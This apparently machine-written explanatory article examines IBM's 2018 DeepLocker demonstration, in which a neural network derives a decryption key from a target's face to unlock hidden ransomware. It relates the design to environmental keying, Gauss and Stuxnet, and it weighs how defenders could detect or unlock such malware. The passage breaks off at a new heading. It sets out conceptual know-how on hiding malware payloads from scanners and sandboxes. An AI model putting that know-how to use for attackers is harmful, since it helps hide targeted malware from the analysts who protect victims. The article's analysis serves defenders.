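# DeepLocker, IBM's 2018 demonstration of malware unlocked by a target's face

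## What IBM showed at Black Hat in August 2018

DeepLocker is malware that three IBM researchers presented in August 2018 at Black Hat USA, a computer security conference in Las Vegas. They called it a proof of concept, built for research and not for use. The researchers hid WannaCry, ransomware that had spread around the world a year earlier, inside a video-conferencing program. The program still worked normally, but it also passed webcam snapshots to a neural network. WannaCry stayed locked for nearly every user, but if one chosen person sat in front of the camera, the network's output unlocked it and the program ran it.

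The payload is the part of a malicious program that does the harm, in this case WannaCry. The carrier application is the harmless-looking program around it. The trigger condition is what must be true of the machine or its user before the payload runs, in this case the presence of one particular face. In the blog post that announced the work, IBM Research (2018) stressed that other malware could replace WannaCry, and that a voice, a location or some feature of the computer could replace the face. IBM also suggested to SecurityWeek, for its article *IBM Researchers Describe “DeepLocker” as a Stealthy, Evasive, Targeted Attack Methodology*, that a neural network could identify a journalist by the writing style of the documents on the machine. The team used publicly available photographs of a sample target for the demonstration, according to Menn's (2018) Reuters story, *New genre of artificial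 intelligence programs take computer hacking to another level*.

IBM offered only a hypothetical account of how the program would reach the victim's computer. IBM Research asked readers to imagine that millions of people had downloaded the application. The company gave SecurityWeek the example of CCleaner, a popular utility that attackers had infected at its source, so that users received the malware along with the real product.

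The three researchers were Marc Ph. Stoecklin, Jiyong Jang and Dhilung Kirat, all of the Cognitive Cybersecurity Intelligence group at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in New York State. Stoecklin managed the group and did most of the talking to the press. Kirat led the DeepLocker study, according to IBM's biography of him, *Dhilung Kirat*.

The talk took place on Thursday 9 August 2018. The conference listing for Kirat and Jang's *DeepLocker* (2018) schedules it for 5 p.m. that day, for sixty minutes, and SecurityWeek also reported a Thursday presentation. Two previews, the Reuters story and eWEEK's *IBM Demonstrates DeepLocker AI Malware at Black Hat*, put the talk on Wednesday 8 August, which is also the date IBM gives for its blog post.

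### Ransomware, signatures, sandboxes and neural networks

Ransomware is malware that encrypts the files on a computer, making them unreadable, so that attackers can demand money for the key. WannaCry encrypted files on more than 300,000 Windows computers in May 2017, and the attackers demanded 300 to 600 dollars in Bitcoin from each victim. WannaCry was also a worm, meaning it copied itself from machine to machine without anyone having to click on anything.

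WannaCry was a slightly strange payload for an attack on one person, since the original would have spread beyond that person's computer. Neither the abstract of the talk nor the blog post explains whether the team kept the spreading part. But WannaCry made sense as a test of concealment. It was among the best-known malware by August 2018, so if a scanner missed it, the malware being unfamiliar could hardly be the reason.

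Antivirus programs have traditionally recognised malware by signatures, which are patterns that the antivirus company extracts from known malicious programs, usually from the code that does the harm. The scanner looks for these patterns in every file it checks. This works well against known malware unless the code has changed or the scanner cannot read it.

A sandbox avoids the second difficulty. Defenders run a suspicious program in this isolated computer environment and watch what it does, so that any damage stays inside. Many security products apply the same idea on the user's own machine. This is called behaviour-based detection, and it identifies malware by what it does rather than by what its code looks like. G DATA's *Deeplocker* (2018), a commentary from a German antivirus company, gives the example of ransomware. Security software can detect it when it suddenly deletes the system's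 backup copies or starts to encrypt large amounts of data without the user asking for it.

A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a picture, and produces other numbers. A deep neural network has many layers of calculation, one after another. Developers train the network by feeding it examples while an algorithm changes the values little by little until the outputs are right. Nobody writes a rule for what the target looks like. What the network has learned is spread across the values, so someone who opens the file finds a mass of numbers and no readable instructions.

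AI researchers usually regard this opacity as a nuisance because they want to know why a network gives the answers it does. G DATA pointed out that it also hinders malware analysts, who are used to finding a program's logic by reading its code. IBM's idea was to use the opacity to the attacker's advantage.

### IBM's history of evasion

IBM Research placed DeepLocker at the end of a thirty-year contest in which each defence met a new way of hiding.

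In the late 1980s and early 1990s, antivirus software detected viruses by their signatures, which are fixed patterns in their code. Virus writers responded with viruses that altered their own code from one copy to the next, so that no fixed pattern matched every copy. Antivirus companies then built tools to analyse disguised code and work out what it would do. During the 1990s, malware writers began to encrypt the payload with tools known as packers, so that the harmful code became readable only in the computer's memory shortly before it ran. Defenders responded with the first sandboxes, where they could run such code safely to see what it did.

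Malware of the 2000s therefore checked for signs of a sandbox, such as a simulated computer or analysts' monitoring programs, and kept its payload locked if it found any. This is still routine, and the blog post cites a May 2018 figure that 98 percent of malware samples used evasive techniques to some extent. Defenders made their sandboxes harder to recognise, sometimes by running samples on real hardware.

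Attackers then began using malware that first checks the machine it has infected. The harmful part arrives or runs only if the machine meets the attackers' criteria. IBM's example was Stuxnet, the worm that, as Menn reported, American and Israeli intelligence agencies used against a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. Stuxnet targeted only certain configurations of one manufacturer's industrial control systems.

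IBM's case for DeepLocker depends on a weakness that all of these methods share. Malware that checks for a target or condition must contain a description of it. A skilled analyst with the right tools can find that description in the code, a configuration file or the network traffic, then supply the expected conditions and watch the payload run. Analysts eventually reverse-engineered Stuxnet. In DeepLocker, the description of the target lies in the values of a neural network, and the key to the payload comes from the victim's face, so by IBM's account an analyst who has the whole program still cannot tell whom it targets or what it would do.

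Older methods of hiding malware stayed in use as new ones appeared. IBM Research acknowledged that sandbox checks were still common, and G DATA observed that packers and script languages invented by malware authors were still giving antivirus programs trouble in 2018. DeepLocker drew on several older methods, including encrypting its payload, as malware had done since the 1990s, and checking its target, as Stuxnet had. Its novelty lay in where it stored the trigger condition and where it got the key, which is narrower than the phrase "a new breed of malware" suggests.

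If it works, the technique is still new and of some importance. SecurityWeek argued that a Stuxnet hidden this way would almost certainly never have escaped or been reverse-engineered (analysed until its workings were understood). IBM's claim supports the point about reverse-engineering but not the one about escape, because hiding a payload does not stop copies of the program from spreading. Menn drew the more modest lesson that people with far fewer resources than a government could achieve something like Stuxnet's precision.

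### AI-aided and AI-embedded attacks

The recording of the talk, Black Hat's *DeepLocker*, covers recent examples of AI in attacks before the history of evasion and DeepLocker itself. IBM distinguished two ways an attacker might use AI. In an AI-aided attack, the AI helps to prepare or run the attack and stays with the attacker. In an AI-embedded attack, the malware contains an AI capability and carries it to the victim's machine.

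A program that the researcher Kevin Hodges showed in New York the same summer fits the first description. Hodges had built it with open-source training tools, and Menn reported that it tried several methods of attack one after another. Such a tool may make the attacker faster or more persistent, but the attack that reaches the victim can be ordinary, with no trace of AI for a defender to find.

DeepLocker's neural network sits inside the carrier application and runs on the victim's computer. Kirat told eWEEK that IBM had trained the model before the program went out. He added that many applications already contain machine learning models, so one in a conferencing program need not arouse suspicion.

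Much malware has to contact a server that the attacker controls, either to receive instructions or to download the payload, and security products often detect it by that traffic. eWEEK wrote that DeepLocker is entirely self-contained and "does need to call out to the internet" for its payload. A "not" is almost certainly missing, because the two claims contradict each other and the article had just explained that watching for outbound connections would not work against DeepLocker. With the "not" restored, the sentence is consistent with everything else IBM said. The neural network, the locked payload and the means of unlocking it all travel together, and the decision to attack is made on the victim's machine with no attacker present.

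Neither term covers attacks on AI systems. IBM had shown at another security conference that April how an attacker could manipulate a machine learning model to corrupt its results.

### Why IBM built it, and what it published

IBM Research wanted the talk to raise awareness that AI-powered threats were coming "very soon", to demonstrate that attackers already had the means to build malware that gets past common defences, and to offer advice on reducing the risk. The team relied on open-source AI tools because it wanted to show what attackers could already do. If DeepLocker had required an IBM invention, it would have shown little about what attackers could build.

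Criminals could copy a published attack method, but the blog post defends publication by comparing it to medicine, where researchers must examine a virus to create the "vaccine". The analogy holds only to the extent that the work led to a defence. IBM promised countermeasures in the talk, including closer monitoring of how applications behave, but its publicity focused much more on the attack. eWEEK described IBM's goal as getting organisations to think about how attackers can use AI and how to reduce the risk, not as promoting fear of AI. *DeepLocker* (Truță, 2018), written for the antivirus company Bitdefender, quoted the talk's closing message that "current defenses will become obsolete".

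IBM Research wrote that nobody had yet seen this class of malware in real attacks, but that it "would not be surprised" if such attacks were already under way. Stoecklin told Menn that it may already have happened and that "we will see it two or three years from now". When SecurityWeek asked whether any government was using the technique, IBM declined to say.

The two statements are compatible, since malware that hides well enough would go unseen. But the second is very hard to test, because any failure to find such malware could be taken as a sign that the attackers are good at hiding it. The only evidence IBM offered for the suspicion was that the AI tools and the malware techniques were both publicly available. This shows that somebody could have combined them, but not that anybody had a reason to. Stoecklin's forecast of two or three years is more useful because it gives a time frame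 that can be checked.

IBM published an abstract, a blog post, slides and a recording of the talk. The publication page, IBM Research's *DeepLocker* (2018), lists the work as a talk and offers the abstract and a link to the video, but no research paper or code. Withholding the code is easy to defend, given what it would do, but it meant that outsiders could not test their own products against the program and had to judge it by IBM's description.

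IBM gave few details about how well DeepLocker evaded detection. In the abstract, IBM Research announced a live demonstration in which the disguised ransomware "remains undetected by malware analysis tools", including antivirus engines and sandboxes. The blog post repeats this claim but elsewhere limits it to "most" antivirus and malware scanners. IBM did not name any products in either text, or say how many scanners the team tried or how often any of them raised an alarm. It also did not compare DeepLocker with the same WannaCry payload under ordinary encryption, so readers cannot tell how much the neural network helped to hide the malware.

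## How a face can serve as a decryption key

DeepLocker hides its target by combining a method that two cryptographers published in 1998 with a kind of trigger the method could not handle.

### Stuxnet's readable check

Analysts could read the check in Stuxnet, which IBM named as a predecessor of DeepLocker. Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien of the security company Symantec described it in their *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011). The worm searched for Windows computers running Step 7, Siemens software for programming industrial controllers. The controller had to be a particular model with a particular communications module. It also had to control at least 33 frequency converters, which set motor speeds, from either or both of two manufacturers. The code contained only identification numbers for these converters, but Symantec traced the numbers to one company in Tehran and one in Finland.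 On matching equipment, the worm recorded about 13 days of operation at the expected frequencies, between 807 and 1,210 hertz, before changing the motor speeds.

Extracting all this took many people at Symantec about three months, and it was possible because the code contained the description of the target. Copies were also easy to find, since Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010.

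Encrypting the description alone would not have solved the attackers' problem. Asghar, Nguyen and colleagues found in *Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation* (2022) that most malware that encrypts parts of itself also carries the decryption routine and key. An analyst can look for the key in the program, or run the program and wait for it to decrypt itself. To prevent this, the attacker has to leave the key out.

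### A key that the program does not carry

Riordan and Schneier, in *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (1998), proposed that a program should build its key from data it finds in its surroundings, a method they called environmental key generation. They were thinking mainly of "mobile agents", programs that move from computer to computer on their owner's behalf. Anyone along the way can take such a program apart. Until the agent finds the right data, it cannot decrypt its own instructions, which is why they called it clueless. They compared it to the sleeper agents in *The Manchurian Candidate*.

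The construction depends on a one-way function, or hash, H. A computer can calculate a hash quickly, but in practice nobody can recover the input from the result. Let N be the observation that should trigger the program, such as the name of a particular machine. The programmer hashes N to get the key, K = H(N), and encrypts the instructions with it. Hashing the key again gives M = H(H(N)). The program contains M and the encrypted instructions, but neither N nor K.

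On each machine, the program hashes the name it finds, hashes the result again, and compares the second hash with M. If they match, the first hash is the key that decrypts the instructions. Otherwise, nothing happens. An analyst can see M and understand how the check works without learning which name would pass it.

In Riordan and Schneier's main example, a harmless one, an inventor wants to search a patent database for a smoke detector with a snooze alarm but does not want the database's owner to learn the idea. A program can search for that phrase without containing it.

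They also described a "directed virus", using the example of Alice, who wants a virus to carry out special instructions only inside a company called Weaseldyne. She finds out that one machine on its internal network is called pooky, hashes the machine's full name to get a key, and encrypts the instructions with that key. The virus requests the list of machine names on each network it reaches and tries the hash of every name as a key. Somebody who catches it elsewhere can tell that it needs a machine name, but not which one or what the encrypted instructions do.

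The method's strength depends on how hard N is to guess, because anyone who guesses N can test the guess. Riordan and Schneier compared this to guessing passwords from a dictionary. They also accepted that an analyst with access to both the program and the right surroundings would learn everything.

Attackers had put the idea into practice by 2012. SecurityWeek reported that year on Gauss, espionage malware found mainly in Lebanon that stole browser passwords and bank customers' details. It also contained a payload that nobody could read. According to *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, an analysis on the antivirus company Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, Gauss derived the payload's key from two names on the infected computer. One came from the list of folders Windows searches for programs, and the other from the folder that holds installed programs. Gauss hashed every pair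 thousands of times and compared each result with a stored value.

Kaspersky's analysts tried millions of combinations of known names without success, then published samples of the encrypted data and asked cryptologists for help. At the end of the year, Securelist's *Hashcat’s GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012) reported that Jens Steube, who wrote a well-known password recovery tool, had released a free cracking program that could test 489,000 combinations a second on one graphics card. A decade later, Asghar and colleagues still knew of nobody who had decrypted the payload.

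Gauss's code accepted a program folder only if its name began with a character outside the basic Latin alphabet, which suggested Arabic, Hebrew or a symbol such as a tilde. The analysts therefore knew that unlocking the payload depended on a folder name and had a hint about its spelling, but they did not know the name or the payload's purpose. Securelist noted that the payload was large enough to hold a Stuxnet-like attack on industrial equipment.

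Gauss is a counterexample to IBM Research's claim that skilled analysts could expose the triggers of earlier targeted malware. It had been one for six years by August 2018, but the blog post mentions Stuxnet and not Gauss.

### From a picture to a key

A machine name is the same string of characters every time a program reads it, so hashing it always produces the same key. Changing a single character would produce a completely different key. Two webcam pictures of the same person, taken a second apart, differ in thousands of pixels. Hashing them would produce two unrelated keys, so a face cannot simply replace N in Riordan and Schneier's construction.

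DeepLocker uses neural networks to bridge this gap. In principle, the process has four steps:

1. The video-conferencing program takes a picture from the webcam.
2. A face recognition network turns the picture into a face embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for pictures of the same person.
3. A second model turns the embedding into the bits of a key, that is, a string of zeros and ones.
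4. The program tries to decrypt the payload with this key. The chosen person's face gives the right key, and WannaCry comes out. Any other face should give a wrong key, which leaves the payload unreadable.

Unlike DeepLocker, a phone that unlocks by face recognition stores a description of its owner's face and checks whether the face in front of it matches closely enough. If DeepLocker stored such a description, an analyst could extract it and present it to the program. Instead, Stoecklin told SecurityWeek, "a key can be derived" once the webcam shows the right person. The program does not need to check separately who is there, because the key either works or does not.

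IBM Research listed three layers of concealment. An analyst should be unable to tell what class of target the malware is looking for (faces or some other visual clue, for example), which particular face it is looking for, or what the payload is meant to do. Gauss had already concealed its particular target and its payload, so DeepLocker's addition is concealing the class.

This layer also looks the weakest. IBM Research made the claim for an analyst who has the "AI model alone", but an analyst who catches DeepLocker would normally have the whole application and could see that it feeds webcam pictures into the network. In a video-conferencing program, a face would be the obvious first guess, though whose face it is would remain well hidden.

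Besides voice, location and writing style, IBM suggested several other triggers. It told SecurityWeek that the malware could also look for behavioural biometrics (habits that distinguish one user from another), an IP address or the presence of a particular application, and it told eWEEK that a particular device or a certain user logging in could be the trigger. Several of these hardly need a neural network. A login name or an IP address is an exact string, so a hash could conceal it much as Gauss concealed its folder names. The network helps with triggers that vary from one observation to the next, such as a face, a voice or somebody's prose.

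### The same key every time, and for nobody else

In the abstract of its talk, IBM promises that the payload will unlock "if—and only if" the malware reaches its target. When the trigger is a face, it is hard to ensure either that the payload unlocks for the target or that it stays locked for everyone else.

*The First Step Towards Modeling Unbreakable Malware* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calls the first requirement "definiteness", meaning that every picture of the target has to produce the same key, whatever the lighting, angle or haircut. According to the paper, DeepLocker's key has 128 bits, and decryption fails if even one is wrong. Face recognition, by contrast, can tolerate small errors because two embeddings only have to be close.

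Producing the correct key requires very high accuracy on each bit. As an illustration, using figures that do not come from IBM, suppose that the model gets each of the 128 bits right 99 percent of the time and that the errors are independent. The chance of a completely correct key is then 0.99^128, or about 28 percent, so the malware would stay locked nearly three out of four times that the target sat in front of the camera. If each bit were right 99.9 percent of the time, the chance of a correct key would rise to 88 percent.

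The example is too pessimistic for two reasons. First, errors are unlikely to be independent, since one dark or blurred picture may spoil many bits while a clear one spoils none. That would make a perfect key more likely at the same average accuracy. Second, the camera supplies more than one picture. If each of ten independent attempts had a 28 percent chance of producing the right key, at least one would succeed about 96 percent of the time. The attack could therefore work even if most pictures produced the wrong key.

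Keeping the malware locked for everyone else is harder than unlocking it for the target. IBM Research imagined millions of downloads. Suppose, again using illustrative figures that are not IBM's, that five million people use the application and one in a million of them looks enough like the target to produce the same key. On average, five bystanders would be attacked along with the target. For a 99 percent chance of hitting no bystanders, the rate would have to be about one in 500 million. Repeated attempts increase the risk because they give every other user more chances to match.

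IBM Research compared DeepLocker to a sniper, in contrast to the "spray and pray" approach of ordinary malware. Hitting five bystanders among five million users would be very few compared with the 300,000 computers WannaCry infected, but still imprecise for an attack meant to hit only its target. These mistakes would also expose the attack if the payload were ransomware, which has to demand money from its victims. An investigator called to a bystander's computer would find the payload already unlocked and would know someone whose face unlocks it.

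A longer key would not prevent false matches. It would be harder to guess at random, but a model that turns every picture of the target into the same key, in all sorts of conditions, may also turn a sufficiently similar face into that key. A stricter model would produce fewer false matches but miss the target more often. Adding details such as location or an IP address, as IBM suggested to SecurityWeek, would help more. If only one user in a thousand were in the right place, regardless of their looks, the expected number of wrong victims would fall from five to 0.005. But the attacker would need to know more about the target, and the attack would fail if the target were somewhere else.

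Neither the blog post nor the abstract gives an error rate for DeepLocker. Neither reports a result on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs often used to test face recognition. Such a result would help show how consistently pictures of one person produce the same key. It would be weak evidence about false matches on the scale IBM had in mind, because the collection covers only about 5,700 people. Even if none of them matched the target, the true rate of false matches could plausibly be as high as one in 1,900, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among five million users, that rate would produce about 2,600 unintended victims.

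Research on legitimate uses of the same idea suggests how difficult it is. *Deep Face Fuzzy Vault* (2021) describes a way to derive keys from faces while protecting the stored facial data. In its best configuration, the system failed to recognise the right person less than 1 percent of the time, at a false-match rate of 0.01 percent. This is a good result for access control, but the same rate applied to five million strangers would produce 500 false matches. The system's security level also averaged only about 28 bits, far below the 128 bits of the key that Ji and colleagues describe. Six years after IBM's talk, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were still treating key generation from faces photographed in everyday conditions as a research problem in *WiFaKey*.

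The demonstration could still have worked despite this, because it only had to recognise one person on a stage in Las Vegas, which is much easier than picking one person out of millions. The sniper comparison is about the harder task, and IBM offered no measurements to support it.

### What was new in 2018

The idea of a payload that stays locked until its surroundings supply the key was already twenty years old when IBM demonstrated DeepLocker, and Riordan and Schneier had described its malicious use from the start. IBM Research's description of DeepLocker as "an entirely new class of malware" is therefore too strong, as is Stoecklin's statement to eWEEK that it was "fundamentally different from any other malware we are aware of".

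Others had developed the method in the meantime. Asghar and colleagues list academic work on "secure triggers", which gave it a more rigorous mathematical basis. They also list the Bradley virus, a design with several encrypted parts that deletes itself if the key derived from its surroundings is wrong. By 2016, security researchers were giving conference talks on a general framework for locking payloads this way.

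Ji and colleagues call DeepLocker the first proof of concept for malware whose purpose stays hidden even from someone who has all of its code. Gauss, which was real malware rather than a proof of concept, also fits that description. Ji and colleagues also mention BIOLOAD, malware from the hacking group FIN7, which used a hash of the victim's computer name for a similar purpose.

The recognisable trigger was new by comparison, and it changes what an attacker has to know. Whoever made Gauss needed the exact names of folders on the target's computer. Asghar and colleagues report that Gauss had a component for collecting such information, which the attackers could use to derive their keys. An attacker using DeepLocker's method would need pictures of a person, and public ones were enough for IBM. Unlike a trigger that relies on hashing alone, this one would still work if the target bought a new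 computer or borrowed somebody else's, as long as the application was installed and the camera had a clear view.

Riordan had joined IBM's research laboratory in Zurich by the time the 1998 paper appeared, according to a footnote on the paper's first page. Neither the abstract nor the blog post that IBM published twenty years later mentions the paper.

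## Could defenders detect it or unlock it?

IBM Research never set out its case against defenders in one place, but the blog post implies an argument in five steps:

1. The program contains no readable trigger condition and no key.
2. Nobody can list the possible triggers and try them all.
3. Analysts therefore cannot find out whom the program targets or what the payload does.
4. The defences in common use depend on that kind of analysis.
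5. The attack therefore stays unseen until it strikes.

The argument is weakest at step 2, at least when the trigger is a face, and step 4 overstates what defences need. A narrower version of the conclusion still holds.

### What an analyst can read in the program

Step 1 holds for the key, which the program does not carry.

DeepLocker's trigger condition is less secure than the one in Riordan and Schneier's construction, which uses a one-way hash. A neural network offers no such guarantee, because it is hard to interpret only as a by-product of training. IBM gave no evidence of how long a determined analyst would need to recover the target's face from the network's weights.

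An analyst can also read the parts of the program outside the neural network. Asghar and colleagues point out that running this kind of program shows which data it collects from the machine. DeepLocker's webcam snapshots would suggest that the trigger is a face, which gives the analyst a starting point for guesses.

### How many faces a defender would have to try

A defender does not have to try every possible trigger condition, although IBM Research was right that it is "virtually impossible to exhaustively enumerate" conditions of every kind.

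Gauss, the 2012 malware with the locked payload, suggests that the weak point of such a design is the range of possible inputs. Its hash function and cipher were already dated, but it made more sense to guess the right pair of folder names than to break either one, because a correct guess would be enough to unlock the payload.

Guessing the target's face can take far less work than guessing the key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and a computer trying a billion a second would need about 10^22 years to get through them. If a defender suspects that the target is one of a million known people, such as politicians, executives and journalists with pictures online, the defender can show the program a picture of each and see whether the payload unlocks. At a tenth of a second per picture, this takes 28 hours on one computer. One picture of the target may not be enough to produce the right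 key, but trying ten of each person would still take only about twelve days.

Only about 2^33 people are alive, so someone with a picture of everyone would need at most about that many guesses to find a key derived from a face alone, however many bits the key had.

Most defenders could search far less widely. A company's security team would only need to know whether the program targets anyone who works there. If the company has 10,000 employees, the team has about 2^13 candidates to check. If the team is worried only about the chief executive, whom G DATA suggested as a possible target, it has one.

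The guesses do not have to include the target, because the face of a stranger who looks similar enough can also work. In *Fuzzy Commitments Offer Insufficient Protection to Biometric Templates Produced by Deep Learning*, Keller, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2020) attacked a login system that protects its users' face data with cryptography. They set it to accept one unrelated face in a thousand, which counts as strict in many face recognition tests. They then tried one photograph each of 5,449 people who were not among the system's 300 users, and unlocked 289 of the 300 accounts. With two other face recognition networks, the attack unlocked 75 and 96 percent of accounts.

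That login system corrects small errors in the key, which DeepLocker does not do in Ji and colleagues' account, so its percentages do not apply to DeepLocker. The same reasoning does apply, because defenders can deliberately trigger a model that is loose enough for bystanders to trigger by accident. If one face in a million produces the right key, a defender who tries a million random faces has a 63 percent chance of unlocking the payload. The attacker can reduce the risk to bystanders with a stricter model, which also makes the defender's search harder. At one in 500 million, the defender would need hundreds of millions of strangers' faces or a picture of the actual target.

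Keller and colleagues found that strangers unlocked some accounts far more often than average, and compared those users' faces to common passwords. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) reports that faces chosen to exploit this unevenness succeeded more often than the system's false-match rate would suggest. A defender could try such faces first.

A case from 2019 shows how quickly hashed inputs can be recovered when the range of possible inputs is small. Attackers had hacked the update servers of the computer maker ASUS and infected an estimated million or more machines, according to Tech Monitor (2019), but they were targeting only about 600, which they identified by the addresses of their network hardware. Kaspersky released a tool for checking whether a machine was on the list, and stored the addresses in it as hashes to keep them secret. The hash function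 was sound, but there were so few possible addresses that Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, recovered 583 of those on the list in less than an hour on a rented machine.

Nobody is known to have found the pair of names that unlocks Gauss, although one graphics card running Steube's cracking program could try about 2^44 combinations in a year. People can name a folder almost anything, and a search for two names has to cover every pairing. Faces are easier to list, and defenders can collect public photographs just as IBM did.

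The defender may not know whether the trigger is a face, and it might instead be a voice, a place or somebody's writing style. If the trigger is a single thing, this uncertainty only adds the candidates of each kind to the search, so ten kinds with a million candidates each would take ten million attempts. The program also has to collect the data it checks for the trigger, which narrows the possibilities.

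A trigger that combines several conditions is harder to guess because the possibilities multiply. A million faces in any of a thousand places make a billion possibilities, or about 2^30, which is still few enough to try. Asghar and colleagues roughly estimate that there are 2^35 possible user names (counting only American first names and surnames), 2^32 internet addresses of the older type, and 2^25 seconds in a year. A trigger that required an exact match on all three would have up to 2^92 possibilities, which is too many to try. The researchers prove that a locked payload resists analysis only if the chance of picking the right surroundings at random is negligible. IBM's claim can therefore be true of a trigger that combines several facts, each hard to guess, but it is not true of a face alone, which is what IBM demonstrated.

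### Ji and colleagues' "unbreakable" malware

Ji and colleagues formalized the claim that nobody can try every trigger as a requirement called "non-enumerability". An analyst guessing at random must have at most a one in 2^128 chance of finding the right input, and at most the same chance of finding the right key. For "definiteness", they required at least 95 percent of the target's pictures to produce the same key and at most 0.5 percent of other pictures to produce it.

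In a test, a neural network gave the same key for 98.5 percent of 1,317 pictures of the actor Tom Cruise and for none of 1,757 other pictures. This is a good result for definiteness but weak evidence of non-enumerability. With no matches in 1,757 attempts, the actual rate of false matches could still be as high as about one in 590, at 95 percent confidence. A model that only just met the looser 0.5 percent limit would unlock after 200 random pictures on average and produce 25,000 false matches among five million users.

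Ji and colleagues inferred that there are more than 2^128 kinds of picture to try from the length of the key, not from a count of faces. They reasoned that so many possible keys must correspond to at least as many kinds of picture. This does not follow, because long keys can be derived from a much smaller set of inputs. For example, if the owner of a safe derives its 39-digit combination from a telephone number, a burglar only has to try the numbers in the telephone book.

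Ji and colleagues' antivirus tests are more useful, because IBM published no comparable figures. Their payload was a component of TrickBot, a well-known malware family. On VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many antivirus engines, 57 of 72 engines flagged the bare payload, but none of 61 flagged the encrypted version. They then tested four finished programs containing the encrypted payload, and in each case only one of the 70 to 72 engines flagged the program.

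Only one of those four programs used a neural network. The other three used simpler triggers and evaded the scanners just as well, and the encrypted payload alone did even better. So encryption defeated the scanners. At most, the neural network makes the program harder for a human analyst to unlock, which a test with antivirus engines cannot measure.

The paper also proposes that security software watch for programs that look up identifying details such as the computer's name, or that keep opening files and pictures in search of a match. The second sign would be of little use against IBM's example, because a video-conferencing program normally keeps reading from the camera.

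### After the first victim

Step 3, the claim that analysts cannot recover the target or the payload, also holds only for a limited time. After an attack, investigators may have both the program and the right environment, which Riordan and Schneier conceded are enough to unlock the payload. They can install the conferencing program on a computer they control, ask the victim to sit in front of the camera, and record what happens when the payload unlocks.

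An attacker might try to remove the evidence. SecurityWeek suggested that a wiper, malware that erases a computer's data, could destroy the machine and all evidence of what had happened. Riordan and Schneier described programs that discard their earlier stages, so that an analyst who arrives afterwards cannot tell what triggered them. But both methods remove the traces from only one machine. In IBM's scenario, millions of other people have the same application, and any intact copy would respond to the victim's face, though defenders would have difficulty knowing which application to suspect.

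Somebody also has to notice the attack. WannaCry displays a ransom demand, but if a spy program quietly copied a victim's documents, the victim might never call an investigator. Even a successful investigation comes too late for the first victim, and it helps other people only if the attacker has more targets or reuses the program.

### Whether defences need the secret

Defenders can block a program without knowing whom it targets. Kaspersky identified Gauss as malware while its payload was still locked, although Gauss also stole passwords, which made it easier to recognise. DeepLocker's carrier application does nothing harmful until the target appears, but once analysts suspect one copy, they can write a signature for any distinctive part of it, including the neural network or the encrypted block.

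Ralf Benzmüller of G DATA made a similar argument a few days after the talk. He accepted that AI could cause problems for signatures based on the harmful code, but said antivirus companies could write signatures for the AI parts instead. For example, a program that calls certain functions from a machine learning library might deserve a closer look.

But many legitimate programs do the same, as Kirat had pointed out to eWEEK. Encrypted code is a similarly poor clue, since software companies use it to protect their intellectual property. Asghar and colleagues give the extreme case of a detector that flags every encrypted program. If all the programs it checks use encryption, it catches all the malware but also flags every legitimate program, so it is no better than guessing.

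Security researchers have nevertheless begun looking for AI as a sign of malware. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) describes CAIRN, an open-source framework from Cisco's Talos research group that is meant to help defenders hunt for such malware. This supports Benzmüller's general point more than his confidence about DeepLocker, because a program that queries an AI model for its next step is easier to tell from ordinary software than one that recognises a face.

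His other objection is stronger. DeepLocker controls when the ransomware runs but doesn't change what it does. WannaCry would still have to encrypt the victim's files, and behaviour-based detection on the victim's computer looks for that. Such detection was already common in 2018 and doesn't require knowing the key or the target. Step 4 is therefore true of signature scanners facing a new program and of sandboxes that never show the program the right face, but not of common defences in general.

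G DATA, which sells behaviour-based detection, recommended one of its own products in its commentary and said it would have stopped the attack. The company reported no test against DeepLocker, whose code IBM had not released. The claim is plausible for WannaCry, which behaves conspicuously. Ji and colleagues, whose paper promoted no such product, also accepted that behaviour-based detection can catch their own malware after it launches.

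### Whether detection comes too late

IBM could reasonably reply that behaviour-based detection acts only once the attack has begun, when the payload is already running on the target's machine.

How much G DATA's objection matters depends on the payload. It applies unusually well to IBM's demonstration, which used ransomware. If security software stops ransomware after it has encrypted twenty files, the victim has lost those files, but the attack has largely failed. A payload that does its damage in a moment, or whose actions resemble normal use of the computer, is much harder to stop in time.

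False matches might also give an early warning. In the earlier example of five million users, the program would attack five bystanders as well as the target. If the six attacks came in random order, the target's would come first only one time in six. Security software on a bystander's computer might therefore catch the payload and alert the antivirus company before the target opened the application. A more precise trigger would remove this chance of a warning.

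Step 5 is partly right. Before the target appears, scanners and sandboxes would probably not flag the program. After that, the attack's success depends on how conspicuous the payload is and how quickly the security software reacts, and the neural network affects neither.

### IBM's countermeasures

IBM Research suggested monitoring how applications behave across users' devices and raising an alarm when a new one does something unexpected. This targets step 5 and could catch the attack without anyone first unlocking the payload. eWEEK described the same idea as looking for departures from a "known good baseline". That baseline has to come from a clean version. If every copy of a conferencing program feeds snapshots to a hidden neural network, this will look normal when the copies are compared with one another, but comparing them with a version from before the attackers got in could expose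 it.

AI-based detectors target step 4 because they learn from examples and so depend less on fixed signatures and rules. IBM also wanted more automation to help security teams work faster. It did not explain in its blog post how either measure would recognise DeepLocker, and Benzmüller thought defenders could manage without a new AI engine.

Defenders can target steps 2 and 3 by deceiving the malware. IBM told eWEEK that it was researching ways to trick AI-powered malware, and the blog post mentions misdirecting and deactivating it. Riordan and Schneier had anticipated this approach in 1998, calling it "Cartesian deception": an analyst lies to a program about its surroundings. Against DeepLocker, a sandbox could replace the webcam picture with photographs of people the defender wants to protect. The photographs must include the target's face or one close to it, so this works best for a company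 or government office with a short list of likely targets.

Better methods for probing neural networks would target step 1. G DATA also concluded from the talk that analysts need new techniques. Face recognition networks may be easier to interpret than they seem. After breaking into the accounts, Keller and colleagues turned the users' stored face data back into pictures, and Amazon's face recognition service matched 64.8 percent of these to the original photographs. But they worked from a stored record of each face, whereas an analyst examining DeepLocker would have only the network.

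## The reception, and the forecast against what followed

Stoecklin told eWEEK that, as of August 2018, IBM had not seen attackers using anything like DeepLocker, but much of the press coverage gave a different impression.

### How the coverage changed the claim

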